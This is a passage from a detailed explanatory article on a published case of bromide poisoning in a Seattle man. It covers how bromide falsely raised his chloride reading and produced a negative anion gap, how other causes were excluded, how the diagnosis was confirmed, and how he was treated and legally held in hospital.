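| GEM 4000 | Electrode, undiluted sample | Arterial whole blood | 107 |
| Abbott C16000 | Electrode, diluted sample | Serum | No result, interference warning |
| Thermo Fisher ICS 600 | Ion chromatography | Serum | 112 |

The value of 112 came from ion chromatography rather than an electrode. In this method, the sample passes through a column that holds back some ions longer than others, so chloride and bromide come out at different times and can be measured separately. Jiang's team considered 112 more accurate than 130, although they acknowledged not using an official reference method. The same instrument measured the patient's bromide at 4.89 mmol/L, less than a quarter of the Seattle man's level. After she switched to tablets without bromide, her chloride was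 106.

The first two instruments in the table both use electrodes on undiluted samples, but their results differed by 23 mmol/L. Jiang and colleagues consulted the manufacturers' documents, which help to explain the difference. According to the VITROS documents, each mmol/L of bromide can add 5 mmol/L to the chloride reading. On the GEM 4000, bromide interferes only at 10 mmol/L, about twice the patient's level. In Abbott's tests, 5 mmol/L of bromide raised a reading from 83.0 to 91.5 mmol/L, or 1.7 mmol/L for each mmol/L of bromide.

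The type of electrode does not account for these differences. *Impact of bicarbonate interference on chloride values* (Monteyne, 2022) lists the electrodes in five manufacturers' analysers. Siemens, Beckman Coulter and Roche use quaternary ammonium membranes. The Abbott analyser and the VITROS 4600, a sister model of the one in Shenzhen, both have silver chloride electrodes, yet the figures for bromide from these two manufacturers differ by a factor of three.

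In *Elevated serum levels of bromine do not always indicate pseudohyperchloremia*, Ito, Ishikawa and colleagues (2010) found an even wider range when they added known amounts of bromide to samples and tested them on four electrode machines. On the most sensitive machine, 10 mEq/L of bromide raised the chloride reading from 94.9 to 139.6, or about 4.5 for each unit of bromide. On the least sensitive, the same amount raised it from 95.0 to 103.0, or 0.8 for each unit. The increases were not proportional to the amount of bromide, so a single value of k is only an approximation even for one machine.

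Rayamajhi and colleagues reported on an 82-year-old man with unexplained bromism. His chloride was 163 on arrival and 175 on repeat, with an anion gap of −65, and six further tests gave results from 167 to above 175. The laboratory later measured his chloride by two methods at the same time. A Siemens electrode gave 135, and a colorimetric test, which uses a colour-changing chemical reaction, gave 103. The electrode also read higher in his urine, at 61 compared with 45 by the colorimetric test.

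The colorimetric result was within the normal range but may still have been wrong, because bromide also interferes with colour tests, though less than with electrode tests. If this test counted each bromide ion as one chloride ion, the patient's true chloride would have been between 83 and 89, depending on which of his two bromide results is used. The case report does not explain why the electrode reading had dropped from the 170s to 135. The patient's family had refused treatment to clear the bromide, so a change of analyser may be a better explanation than a fall in his bromide level.

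A French team compared three ways of measuring chloride in a 36-year-old woman over 16 days (Hardy, 2000, *Bromide poisoning and false hyperchloraemia*). They used an electrode, a colour test and coulometry, which measures the electric current needed to make chloride react. Bromide interferes least with coulometry, according to *Mind the Gap*. The woman had already been in hospital twice with neurological and psychiatric symptoms, and nobody had found the cause. On her third stay, the false chloride reading led to the diagnosis.

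Many other patients with bromide in their blood have had higher chloride readings than the Seattle man. The infant in *Mind the Gap*, who took sodium bromide for seizures, had a chloride of 179 and an anion gap of −56. *Spurious Hyperchloremia and Negative Anion Gap in a Child with Refractory Epilepsy* (Chegondi and Totapally, 2016) describes a child on potassium bromide with a chloride of 171 and a gap of −52. Two other patients had a lower chloride of 137. *Acute Bromide Intoxication in a Patient with Preserved Renal Function* (Munekawa, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports it in a 70-year-old woman who also had a negative gap, and *Pseudo-Hyperchloremia* (Biaz, Zirar and colleagues) reports it in a hospital patient in Rabat who had been self-medicating with a bromide compound.

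The Rabat report describes that patient's anion gap as normal, but a chloride of 137 would make the gap clearly negative if sodium and bicarbonate were normal, as the report implies. The patient's chloride fell to 109 within a week of stopping the drug.

Lelievre and Deguigne (2025), who work in toxicology, advise doctors to suspect bromide poisoning when a negative anion gap appears together with a falsely high chloride reading. But a normal chloride reading doesn't rule out bromism, because a machine like the least sensitive one in Ito's experiment could give that result for a patient who has it.

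### An estimate of the man's true chloride

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives no chloride result from a method that avoids the interference. The balance of charges allows an estimate. Suppose the ions that the anion gap normally reflects were at their usual levels, leaving a gap of about 6. His sodium then had to balance his chloride, his bicarbonate, his bromide and those 6 mEq/L:

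true chloride = 141 − 36 − 21 − 6 = 78 mmol/L

The chloride reading of 126 was 48 too high, so the true level was 78, which is 20 below the bottom of the normal range. The bromide level was 21, so each unit of bromide added about 2.3 units to the chloride reading. That falls between the manufacturers' figures of 1.7 and 5.

Jiang's patient offers a check on the same calculation, because the laboratory also measured her chloride by other methods. Her sodium was 138, her carbon dioxide content (nearly all of it bicarbonate) was 19 and her bromide was 4.9, which gives an estimated chloride of 108. That is close to the GEM 4000 reading of 107 and the chromatography result of 112. The estimate also implies that each unit of bromide added about 4.5 to the VITROS reading, near the manufacturer's figure of 5.

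In a second comparison case, from Thailand, Vasuvattakul, Lertpattanasuwan and colleagues (1995) treated a patient who became confused and hallucinated after a month on a sedative mixture containing potassium bromide. The chloride reading was 176, the gap was −60 and the bromide level was 44 mEq/L, about twice the Seattle man's. Taking 6 as the normal gap, each unit of bromide added about 2.5 to the chloride reading, close to the 2.3 in the Seattle case.

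The estimate of the man's true chloride depends only moderately on the choice of 6 for the normal gap. Gaps from 3 to 9 give a true chloride between 81 and 75, and a gap of 12, the midpoint of the older range, gives 72. His phosphate was very low and he was badly nourished, so his normal gap may have been smaller than most people's, which would make his true chloride slightly higher. His high bicarbonate may also have raised the chloride reading a little, since some membrane electrodes respond weakly to bicarbonate.

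Timing is a larger problem. The chloride reading came from his first tests, but the bromide sample is undated and could be from days later. For any bromide level on arrival, his results fit this equation:

k = 1 + 27 ÷ bromide

If his bromide level was 21 mmol/L, k is 2.3. If he arrived with 30 mmol/L and treatment lowered it to 21 before the measurement, k is 1.9 and his true chloride was only 69 mmol/L. If k is 1.7, Abbott's figure, he would have arrived with about 39 mmol/L, or 3,100 milligrams per litre. That is close to one of the published thresholds for possible death, and a level that high is unlikely in a man whose neurological examination was normal.

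The higher figures fit even less well. Watanabe and colleagues' rule of thumb is that 5 mEq/L of bromide raises an electrode reading by 20, which makes k equal to 4. At that value, the man would have had only 9 mmol/L of bromide on arrival, and his level would have had to more than double afterwards. That could hardly have happened unless he kept taking bromide in hospital. So the hospital's analyser was probably one of the less sensitive ones, with a k of about 2.3 or somewhat lower.

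The next table shows the chloride readings different electrodes might have given for the same blood, with a true chloride of 78 and a bromide level of 21. It assumes that the interference is proportional to the bromide level, which Ito and colleagues found is not strictly true.

| Added to the reading by each unit of bromide | Chloride reading, mmol/L | Anion gap, mEq/L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a test specific to chloride) | 78 | 27 |
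| 0.8 (Ito's least sensitive machine) | 95 | 10 |
| 1 (equal response to both ions) | 99 | 6 |
| 1.7 (Abbott's figure) | 114 | −9 |
| 2.3 (estimate for the man's hospital) | 126 | −21 |
| 4.5 (Ito's most sensitive machine) | 173 | −68 |
| 5 (VITROS figure) | 183 | −78 |

The error in the hospital's chloride test made the poisoning visible. A test that measured only chloride would have produced a gap of 27, because the sum would have left out bromide, which is also a negative ion. Doctors would have seen a low chloride and a high gap, and they would probably have started looking for an acid such as lactic acid. If the electrode had been equally sensitive to both ions, the chloride and the gap would have been normal, and the blood tests would have shown no sign of bromide.

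The anion gap could not show how much bromide he had taken in. Woody and colleagues found that it correlated well with measured bromide, and suggested that doctors treating epilepsy with bromide could use routine blood results to monitor bromide levels. That works if the laboratory knows its analyser's k. The same gap of −21 could mean about 540 milligrams of bromide per litre on a machine with a k of 5 and over 2,000 on one with a k of 2, so the doctors needed to measure bromide directly.

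### The carbon dioxide and bicarbonate results

The blood gas test showed a second disturbance, which bromide does not obviously explain. The man's venous blood had a pH of 7.35, which is normal for a vein sample, but its carbon dioxide pressure (Pco2) was 64 millimetres of mercury, where 40 to 50 is typical, and its bicarbonate was 35, about 10 above normal.

Carbon dioxide forms an acid when it dissolves in blood, and bicarbonate neutralises acid. The lungs control the first and the kidneys the second. The pH depends on the ratio between them:

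pH = 6.1 + log₁₀ [bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × Pco2)]

His pH would have been about 7.21, which is clearly acidic, if his bicarbonate had been a normal 25 and his carbon dioxide unchanged. It would have been about 7.50, which is clearly alkaline, if his venous carbon dioxide had been a normal 46 and his bicarbonate unchanged. The effects of his carbon dioxide, which doctors call respiratory acidosis, and his bicarbonate, which they call metabolic alkalosis, nearly cancelled out.

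His doctors attributed the high bicarbonate to compensation and chloride depletion. In compensation, the kidneys retain bicarbonate to offset a lasting rise in carbon dioxide. Chloride depletion has an effect because the kidneys remove surplus bicarbonate partly by exchanging it for chloride in the fluid that will become urine. When that fluid contains little chloride, the exchange slows and bicarbonate stays in the blood.

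Both reasons are plausible and can occur together. A common rule is that bicarbonate rises by about 4 mmol/L for every 10 mmHg of lasting increase in carbon dioxide. His carbon dioxide was about 18 mmHg above normal, which predicts a bicarbonate of roughly 32 mmol/L. The measured value was 35 to 36, and chloride depletion could explain the difference. The estimated chloride of 78 supports this, as does the doctors' report that the alkalosis resolved after he received fluids and electrolytes.

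Bromide poisoning by itself does not usually cause alkalosis. Rayamajhi's patient had a normal blood gas result despite a bromide level in the same range, the infant in *Mind the Gap* had a bicarbonate of 21, and Jiang's patient had a carbon dioxide content of 19. Unlike the Seattle man, none of them had tried to eliminate chloride from their food.

The high carbon dioxide is harder to explain. People breathe a little less when their blood is alkaline, which lets carbon dioxide build up, but the usual response to a bicarbonate of 35 would raise venous carbon dioxide only to the mid-50s. It would also leave the blood slightly alkaline, and his was not. Something else was probably raising his carbon dioxide, and must have been for days if his kidneys had time to compensate. His doctors described the respiratory acidosis as "of unclear cause".

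Bromide is one possible explanation, because it depresses the nervous system. *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke’s encephalopathy*, a report on two patients, lists weak breathing among the effects of acute poisoning with bromine compounds. But those patients had taken bromisoval, a sedative that can slow breathing before the body turns it into bromide. The report cautions against attributing all such symptoms to bromide. The Seattle man was alert enough to argue about his water and try to escape, which does not suggest heavy sedation. His very low phosphate is another possible explanation, since a severe shortage weakens the muscles used for breathing.

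The sample may also have made his carbon dioxide look higher than it was. Blood in a vein carries carbon dioxide that the surrounding tissue has just released, and it picks up more when it flows slowly. The oxygen pressure in his sample was only 23 millimetres of mercury, which is low even for a vein and suggests that the blood had moved slowly through his arm. Blood from an artery would have been a better measure of how well he was breathing, and might have shown carbon dioxide closer to normal.

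## How the other explanations were excluded and bromide confirmed

The man's anion gap of −21 gave the doctors good reason to distrust his chloride reading. But several substances besides bromide can distort that reading, and some illnesses lower the gap without any error in the test. The doctors narrowed the possible causes with two blood tests, a consultation with Poison Control and a medical reference work. Results they already had are also evidence against most of the causes other than bromide.

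### The possible causes of a negative gap

AJKD Blog's *An Unexpected Gap* (2015) summarises how Michael Emmett, a kidney specialist, grouped the causes of a negative gap. The laboratory may have made a one-off mistake. The blood may contain too little of the negatively charged substances that the formula leaves out, chiefly the protein albumin, or too much of the positively charged ones, such as lithium. Or the test may consistently read sodium too low, or chloride or bicarbonate too high.

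Negative anion gaps are rare. In *Data on the clinical, analytical, and laboratory factors associated with negative anion gaps*, Laakman, Fleishhacker and Krasowski (2022) searched 2.84 million blood samples from 12 years at the University of Iowa's hospitals. They found 133 with a negative gap, about one in 21,000, and only four of those came from the emergency department. After reading the patients' charts, the researchers attributed 63 of the 133 to laboratory mistakes, contaminated samples and similar errors, and none to bromide, lithium or salicylate, the substance that aspirin becomes in the body.

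The 63 could include an unrecognised case of bromism, because the Iowa team counted a result as a mistake if it met two of four conditions. Two of these were that the patient's history offered no other likely explanation and that the doctors had dismissed the result as a laboratory error. A case in which doctors overlooked bromide could easily have met both.

The Seattle doctors discussed the possible causes with Poison Control, whose nurses, pharmacists and toxicologists advise doctors as well as the public. They also read UpToDate, a subscription website for clinicians that is revised as new evidence appears. Eichenberger and colleagues credit both with helping them diagnose bromism, but do not say who first mentioned bromide.

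The man's negative anion gap and normal sodium level suggested pseudohyperchloremia, a falsely high chloride reading. His doctors checked for two of its causes, salicylate and high blood fats. Both results were normal, which left bromism as the most likely explanation.

### Tests with a reported result

Salicylate was the most urgent possibility, because an aspirin overdose can kill but is treatable. Salicylate can also cause confusion and hallucinations, and it interferes with many chloride electrodes. Haber and colleagues illustrate this interference with an arthritis patient who takes aspirin and has nausea, ringing ears, a chloride reading of 115 and an anion gap of 0.

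The size of the error depends on the electrode and, according to AJKD Blog, grows as the electrode ages. *Acute Salicylate Toxicity*, a review for emergency doctors, cites a hospital whose Siemens analyser read chloride 15 per cent too high when salicylate exceeded 60 milligrams per decilitre, a toxic level. With an error of that size, the man's true chloride would have been about 110 and his anion gap would still have been −5. Salicylate could therefore have explained his results only if the electrode used for his test was more sensitive to it than the Siemens one.

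His blood gas test was also evidence against aspirin poisoning. Salicylate stimulates breathing, which lowers carbon dioxide, and it makes acids build up in the blood, which use up bicarbonate. The man's carbon dioxide and bicarbonate were both high. Vomiting can hide the drop in bicarbonate by raising it again, so the doctors still needed the salicylate level to rule out aspirin.

The hospital's method of measuring chloride weakens the case for testing his blood fats. Chegondi and Totapally, citing a 1983 report, list severe hyperlipidaemia, a very high level of fat in the blood, among the causes of a falsely high chloride reading. Fat makes serum cloudy, which can upset tests that work by measuring light, but the Seattle hospital used an electrode. Many hospital electrodes work on diluted samples, and *Chloremia Disturbances in Critical Care* describes the opposite error for these. The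 reading is calculated as if about 93 per cent of the plasma were water. When fat takes up some of that space, the sample contains less water, and so less chloride, than the calculation allows for, and the reading is too low.

High blood fats can also lower the anion gap by making sodium read too low, but for that to explain his result, his true sodium would have had to be dangerously high. This explanation was already unlikely, and his normal blood fat result ruled it out.

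The man's urine drug screen and blood alcohol were also normal. These results were more relevant to his mental state than to his chloride, since neither recreational drugs nor alcohol would produce an anion gap of −21. Neither test could have detected the bromide. A standard urine screen looks for only a few groups of drugs, such as amphetamines, cocaine and opioids.

### Explanations without a reported test

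The doctors do not mention repeating the first chloride test. But the chloride reading and the anion gap returned to normal "gradually" over three weeks, so the laboratory must have measured them many times, and a one-off error would have disappeared at the second test.

A badly calibrated machine could repeatedly give falsely high chloride readings, but it would do so for every patient. Rayamajhi and colleagues checked for this in a different patient with unexplained bromism. Their laboratory found no calibration fault, and nobody else in the hospital had an abnormally high chloride at the time. Eichenberger and colleagues describe no such check for the Seattle man, but a fault that affected only him for three weeks and slowly faded would be very strange.

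Low albumin was a reasonable suspicion because the man ate so little. The narrative includes no albumin result, but even having no albumin at all would have lowered his anion gap only to about −4.

The man had respiratory acidosis, a build-up of carbon dioxide, along with high bicarbonate. In Iowa, 47 of the 133 samples with a negative gap came from patients with long-standing respiratory acidosis and high bicarbonate, and two thirds of those 47 also had low albumin. But the kidneys normally excrete chloride as they retain bicarbonate. With his sodium and bicarbonate and a normal gap of 6, his chloride should have been about 99. Only six of the Iowa samples had high readings for both chloride and bicarbonate without a low sodium.

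Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, lowers the gap because it adds positive charge that isn't counted in the formula. Chloride rises to balance it, so the high chloride is real. Lowering the man's gap from 6 to −21 would have required 27 millimoles of lithium per litre of blood. Patients on treatment have about 1, and several times that can be fatal. The narrative includes no lithium test, and he had no psychiatric history to suggest he had been prescribed it.

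Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, can release large amounts of a single antibody into the blood. If the antibody is of the class called IgG, it usually carries a positive charge and lowers the gap, while IgA antibodies are negatively charged and raise it. Six Iowa patients had a negative gap with such proteins in their blood. But the effect is too small to explain the Seattle man's result. IgG molecules are so heavy that even 100 grams per litre, an enormous amount, is less than 0.7 millimoles per litre, so each molecule would have to carry about 40 positive charges to produce his result. Myeloma also often damages the kidneys, and his creatinine was normal.

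Iodide is harder to exclude from the first blood results. It is chemically similar to bromide, and chloride electrodes also respond to it, so enough iodide could have produced the same reading. People absorb it from some medicines, supplements and antiseptics, and from the contrast dyes that make blood vessels visible on scans. The man denied taking medicines or supplements, but this is weak evidence because he had not mentioned the sodium bromide either. The best evidence against iodide is that the amount of bromide measured in his blood can explain the whole error in the chloride reading, although a small contribution from iodide remains possible.

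Cyanide poisoning was unlikely, though a doctor might consider it because the man feared someone was poisoning him and AJKD Blog lists cyanide as a cause of falsely high chloride. Cyanide acts within minutes or hours and usually causes severe acidosis, but this man walked into the emergency department with normal vital signs and a normal pH for venous blood.

Heavy metals such as lead, mercury and arsenic cannot explain the man's blood results, although they can cause psychiatric illness and would fit a poisoning in someone who distilled his own water. Even at 1,000 micrograms per litre of blood, a level of severe poisoning, lead adds only about 0.01 milliequivalents of positive charge per litre, which is far too little to change the anion gap. A metal also could not have caused the false chloride reading. Eichenberger and colleagues say they considered heavy metals but report no test for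 them, so a metal could in principle have contributed to his mental symptoms.

### How the laboratory measured his bromide

The laboratory used inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry (ICP-MS), which identifies atoms by their mass. *Metal Cation Detection in Drinking Water* describes the steps. The instrument sprays the liquid sample into a plasma, a stream of electrically charged argon gas. The plasma reaches 6,000 to 10,000 kelvin, according to *Determination of aluminum concentrations in biological specimens*. At that temperature, molecules break apart into atoms, many of which lose an electron and become positive ions.

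The ions then pass between metal rods that carry a changing voltage. At each setting, only ions with one ratio of mass to charge reach the detector, and the rest fly off course. The detector counts the ions, and the laboratory compares the count with counts from samples of known concentration.

This avoids the problem with the chloride electrode. Bromine atoms have a mass of 79 or 81 atomic mass units and chlorine atoms 35 or 37, so no amount of chloride can be mistaken for bromide in such a machine.

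Contrast dyes containing iodine or gadolinium can also cause errors, so Quest Diagnostics' *Bromine Total, Serum/Plasma* tells patients to avoid them for 96 hours before the test. Gadolinium probably interferes because some of its atoms have a mass of 158 and can lose two electrons, which gives them the same mass-to-charge ratio as a singly charged bromine atom of mass 79. Rayamajhi and colleagues had to consider this kind of error because their patient had a contrast scan before his first bromide test. A second test confirmed the high level.

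Eichenberger and colleagues mention neither a contrast scan nor a second bromide measurement. A false bromide result is still very unlikely, because the man's chloride reading was off by about as much as that amount of bromide would cause, and he later said he had been eating sodium bromide.

The method also measures all the bromine in the sample, whether from bromide ions or a drug, because the plasma destroys molecules. This limitation matters little here because sodium bromide supplies only bromide ions.

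### What 1,700 milligrams per litre means

The man's bromide level of 1,700 mg/L was about 230 times the upper limit of the reference range of 0.9 to 7.3 mg/L. *Methyl Bromide as Metabolite Serum or Plasma* (2019), a sample laboratory report from ARUP Laboratories, explains where an identical range came from. NMS Labs tested 129 people and used the middle 95 per cent of their results. The range shows what is usual in people without special exposure, so a result above 7.3 mg/L does not by itself indicate poisoning.

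A comparison with patients who take bromide as medicine makes his level look less extreme.

| Person or group | Bromide, mg/L | Bromide, mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Reference range, from 129 people | 0.9–7.3 | 0.01–0.09 |
| Girl of 12 taking potassium bromide for epilepsy | 691 | 8.6 |
| Treatment range for epilepsy | 750–1,490 | 9.4–18.7 |
| Man of 82 with unexplained bromism | 1,100 and 1,600 | 14 and 20 |
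| Man in the Seattle case | 1,700 | 21 |

The treatment range comes from BC Pathology, a British laboratory service, which warns that individual responses vary widely. The Seattle man's level was only about 14 per cent above the top of that range. The girl's doctors, Chegondi and Totapally, used a lower range of 200 to 1,000 mg/L. She arrived with a fever and altered consciousness, and tested positive for influenza. Her doctors thought bromide poisoning was possible but could not distinguish its effects from those of the infection.

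Much lower blood bromide levels are a concern after exposure to methyl bromide, a toxic gas used to kill pests. According to ARUP's sample report, workers exposed to it had more disturbances in their brain recordings when their blood bromide exceeded 12 mg/L. Bromide in those workers is only a marker of how much gas they absorbed, so the man's level, about 140 times that threshold, does not mean he was 140 times more poisoned.

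The result probably took days to arrive. Seattle Children's, another hospital in the city, sends its bromide samples to NMS Labs by overnight courier, according to the *Bromide Level* page in its test catalogue. The hospital cannot request the test urgently, and results take five to seven days. The reference range in the man's case matches the one from NMS Labs, so his sample may well have gone there too. If so, his doctors had to treat him for several days before they could confirm the diagnosis.

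### What the man reported once he improved

As his psychosis eased, the man described his recent symptoms and explained his use of sodium bromide. Blood tests could show that he had taken in bromide but not its source, so his account supplied the most important information missing from the diagnosis.

Some of the man's symptoms are stronger evidence of bromism than others. Acne and unsteadiness are recognised signs, and the two together are more specific than either alone. Tiredness and insomnia have many causes. Cherry angiomas are common in people of sixty, so his are weak evidence even if bromide contributed to them. Staff noticed his thirst on admission, before he could describe it as a recent change.

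He described the unsteadiness as slight, so doctors could easily have missed it in the neurological examination on arrival. Acne is visible, but a doctor with no reason to suspect bromide might not have recorded a few spots on a paranoid patient's face.

### Which came first

Eichenberger and colleagues report that the doctors suspected bromism before the man gave his explanation. They describe his later symptoms as "further suggesting bromism", which makes sense only if they had already considered it. The fasting blood test usually requires an overnight fast, so the doctors probably settled on bromism no earlier than the morning after he arrived.

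The treating doctors' account is better evidence than two articles that suggest the reverse. The headline of Dolan's August 2025 article implies that the illness was a mystery until the doctors heard about ChatGPT. Packer's December 2025 article in Psychiatric Times also puts the man's explanation first, but Packer had no part in his care and cited the case report and news stories about it. Packer's article also lists "lowered chlorine levels" among the laboratory findings, although the laboratory reported high chloride. The man's true chloride level was probably low, but no published test showed this.

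The doctors wrote this account after they knew the answer, and they do not give the dates when they ordered the bromide test, received the result or learned from the man about the salt. If the result took a week, he may have told them before it arrived. The account suggests that they suspected bromide first, but it is unclear whether his explanation or the test result came next.

Doctors can certainly reach the diagnosis without a known source, as Rayamajhi and colleagues did.

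Packer's description better fits another patient, the man with diabetes who drank Bromo-Seltzer. Packer was a medical student in Chicago at the time and told the story in 2014 in Psychiatric Times' *Altered Mental State*. The patient, Mr T, was nearly 60 and had been wandering the streets at night and seeing ghosts. The junior doctor in charge was convinced that Mr T's blood sugar was too low and gave him a large dose of glucose before the results came back showing that it was dangerously high.

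The tests also showed a high chloride level, which the team dismissed as a laboratory error. A psychiatrist in training suspected a physical brain disease, and a neurologist in training also suggested paranoid schizophrenia. Nobody suspected bromide until Packer ran out of questions for Mr T's wife and asked about her husband's constant burping. She took a blue bottle of Bromo-Seltzer out of her handbag and said how much of it he drank.

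Packer had recently come across bromine while reading about the painter Goya and lead poisoning. The team ordered a bromine test only after a textbook in the residents' room confirmed that bromine could cause such an illness. The laboratory lost the first samples, but later ones showed a raised level. By then, the fluids Mr T had been receiving for his high blood sugar had begun to clear the bromide. The doctors later learned that the high chloride they had dismissed had been a clue.

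## Treatment, involuntary hold and recovery

Doctors began treating the man before they could confirm the diagnosis. They monitored him in a telemetry bed while they corrected the levels of salts in his blood. Low phosphate was probably the most urgent problem, because his level was below 1 milligram per decilitre (the normal range is 2.5 to 4.5) and a shortage that severe can disturb the heart's rhythm.

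### Low phosphate and refeeding syndrome

Cells need phosphate to make ATP, the molecule that supplies most of their energy. When phosphate runs very low, muscles weaken, including the heart and the breathing muscles. Some patients become confused or have seizures.

His doctors thought the cause was refeeding syndrome, a dangerous shift of salts that can occur when a badly undernourished person starts eating again. During starvation, the body burns mainly fat and makes little insulin. It slowly loses phosphate, potassium and magnesium, but blood levels can look normal because cells release some of their stores. When the person eats carbohydrate, insulin rises and drives glucose and these minerals into the cells, and blood levels of the minerals can fall sharply within days. Patients have died of heart failure or abnormal heart rhythms, and a shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1) can damage the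 brain. Doctors try to prevent the syndrome by increasing food slowly and replacing the minerals and thiamine.

The suspicion was based on the man's diet. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he described an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. Strict vegetarians often lack B12, which comes from animal foods. But fruit and vegetables are the main sources of vitamin C and folate, so his diet must have been narrow even for a vegetarian.

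The timing fits refeeding less well, because his phosphate was already below 1 in the first blood tests, before the hospital had fed him. Refeeding could explain that result only if he had started eating more shortly before he came in, and the published account mentions no such change. Months of poor eating may have been enough to lower his phosphate. A lack of vitamin D, which helps the gut absorb phosphate, could also have contributed, but the doctors did not test for it.

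Munekawa and colleagues found a phosphate level of 0.9 in their 70-year-old patient with bromide poisoning, also on admission. She weighed about 34 kg and had eaten little for a week. She was also breathing very fast, which moves phosphate from the blood into the cells. Her doctors saw refeeding syndrome as a future risk and raised her calorie intake slowly. The Seattle man faced the same risk once he began eating hospital meals, whatever had lowered his phosphate.

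### Removing bromide with salt water

Bromide has no specific antidote, according to a toxicology chapter published by Skyscape, and activated charcoal, which traps many poisons in the gut, does not bind bromide ions. Doctors first stop the patient's bromide intake, then give intravenous saline so that the kidneys excrete more bromide, a treatment called saline diuresis.

Normal saline contains 9 grams of table salt per litre. Its chloride concentration is 154 millimoles per litre, about 50% higher than in healthy blood. This chloride competes with bromide for reabsorption in the kidneys. The saline also increases urine flow, which leaves the kidneys less time to reabsorb either ion.

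Skyscape's chapter advises giving saline fast enough to produce 2 to 4 ml of urine per kilogram of body weight an hour. For a 70 kg man, that is 3.4 to 6.7 litres of urine a day, several times the usual amount. That much fluid can overload a weak heart, and the extra urine carries away other minerals, including phosphate, which this man could not spare.

Doctors sometimes add a loop diuretic such as furosemide, which blocks a pump in the kidney tubes that reabsorbs sodium, potassium and chloride. More salt, water and bromide then leave in the urine. Giving a diuretic without saline would be a mistake in bromism because it would deplete the body's chloride. It would have been especially unwise for this man, whose lack of chloride had probably already helped raise his blood bicarbonate above normal.

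Without treatment, bromide's half-life is about 12 days. Rayamajhi and colleagues report that saline with a loop diuretic reduces it to less than three days, citing a 1966 paper on patients who received the loop diuretic ethacrynic acid and mannitol, which draws water into the urine. Munekawa's team reports that saline alone cuts the half-life to a quarter, or about three days. *Mind the Gap* also gives three days, for patients with normal kidneys. If these figures are right, most of the benefit comes from the saline, and the diuretic mainly helps patients get rid of the fluid.

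Haemodialysis removes bromide much faster, with a half-life of a few hours. A machine pumps the patient's blood past a thin membrane, and small ions such as bromide cross into a fluid on the other side. The method works well for bromide because bromide does not bind to blood proteins. One session may not be enough, since the level may rise again afterwards as bromide moves out of the cells into the blood.

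Dialysis requires a large tube in a vein and carries risks, so doctors reserve it for patients whose kidneys work poorly, who are severely poisoned or who do not improve with fluids. Munekawa's patient had 936 mg of bromide per litre of blood and recovered without dialysis. The Seattle man had a higher level, but his creatinine was normal, which suggests that his kidneys could clear the bromide.

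Eichenberger and colleagues recommend "aggressive saline diuresis" for bromism, but they write only that their own patient received intravenous fluids and electrolytes. They do not give the type or amount, and they mention neither a diuretic nor dialysis. The fluids probably contained sodium chloride (table salt), because his high bicarbonate returned to normal after treatment, and a bicarbonate excess caused by chloride depletion seldom clears until the patient gets chloride.

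### The legal basis for keeping him in hospital

All of this required him to stay in hospital, but he tried to escape within the first day. His doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold for "grave disability". This is a legal term, and the hospital was very probably in Seattle, so Washington State law would have applied.

Washington State law (*RCW 71.05.020*) defines two forms of grave disability, both of which must result from a behavioural health disorder. In the first, the person is in danger of serious physical harm because he is failing to meet his essential needs for health or safety. In the second, his everyday functioning has severely deteriorated, with repeated and escalating loss of control over his thoughts or actions, and he is not receiving care essential to his health or safety.

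Neither definition of "grave disability" requires the condition to last, and the disorder does not have to be a primary psychiatric illness such as schizophrenia. The same law defines a mental disorder as "any organic, mental, or emotional impairment" with a substantial adverse effect on a person's thinking or self-control. "Organic" here means having a physical cause, so a psychosis produced by a poison can qualify even if it will end once the poison is gone.

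Eichenberger and colleagues do not say which form they relied on. The first fits well, because the man was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him, and his phosphate was dangerously low. If he had gone home, he would also have had his sodium bromide, though his doctors may not have known that yet.

The second form is plausible too, since his paranoia grew and he began to hallucinate within 24 hours. In *In re the Detention of H.T.*, Smith (2026) held for the Washington Court of Appeals that a "repeated" loss of control requires no earlier episode and that behaviour over a couple of days can be enough. The patient, a 28-year-old nursing student with no history of mental illness, became convinced that the world was unsafe, tried to leave the emergency department and, during her treatment, thought she had been poisoned. The court rejected an argument similar to one a lawyer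 might make for the Seattle man, that one bad day in someone with no psychiatric history is not a "repeated" loss of control. The ruling came after his stay, but it cited a 2018 decision that had already found no need for a previous hospitalisation.

According to the same opinion, neither mental illness alone nor a doctor's belief that treatment would be in the patient's best interests is enough to confine someone. The state has to show that the care is essential, that harm is likely without it, and that the person cannot make a rational decision about treatment. Confining the man would have been much harder to justify if he had understood his condition and still wanted to go home, but he thought the water might be poisoned.

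Washington State law lets hospital staff detain a patient who asks to leave only long enough to notify a designated crisis responder, a mental health professional who decides whether to hold the person further. If the patient has already been admitted, the responder must normally decide by the next day the courts are open. If the patient is in an emergency room and refuses admission, the responder must decide within six hours of the call, not counting time before the patient is medically stable enough to be assessed.

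*RCW 71.05.153* lets the responder order emergency custody for up to 120 hours when grave disability puts a person in imminent danger. *RCW 71.05.210* then requires the hospital to release the patient unless he agrees to stay or a court orders further treatment. A first court order can add 14 days, for a total of 19. The man was in hospital for three weeks, so he may have stayed voluntarily for part of that time. His doctors do not say how long the hold lasted or whether a court was involved.

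### What risperidone could and could not do

The doctors also started risperidone and gradually raised the dose to 3 mg a day, a moderate dose for schizophrenia. Risperidone blocks receptors for dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers. Too much dopamine activity seems to make ordinary events feel significant or threatening, which may be how some delusions form. Blocking dopamine's effects can reduce hallucinations and paranoia whether they come from schizophrenia or a drug.

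Risperidone is meant to keep a patient like this one safer during the days or weeks it takes for the bromide to clear. A man who is less frightened is more likely to drink water and leave his drip in place. The drug does not help the kidneys excrete bromide or act on the chloride channels through which bromide is thought to affect nerve cells.

The drug can cause drowsiness and unsteadiness, as bromide does. It can also slightly delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which is more dangerous when potassium or magnesium is low.

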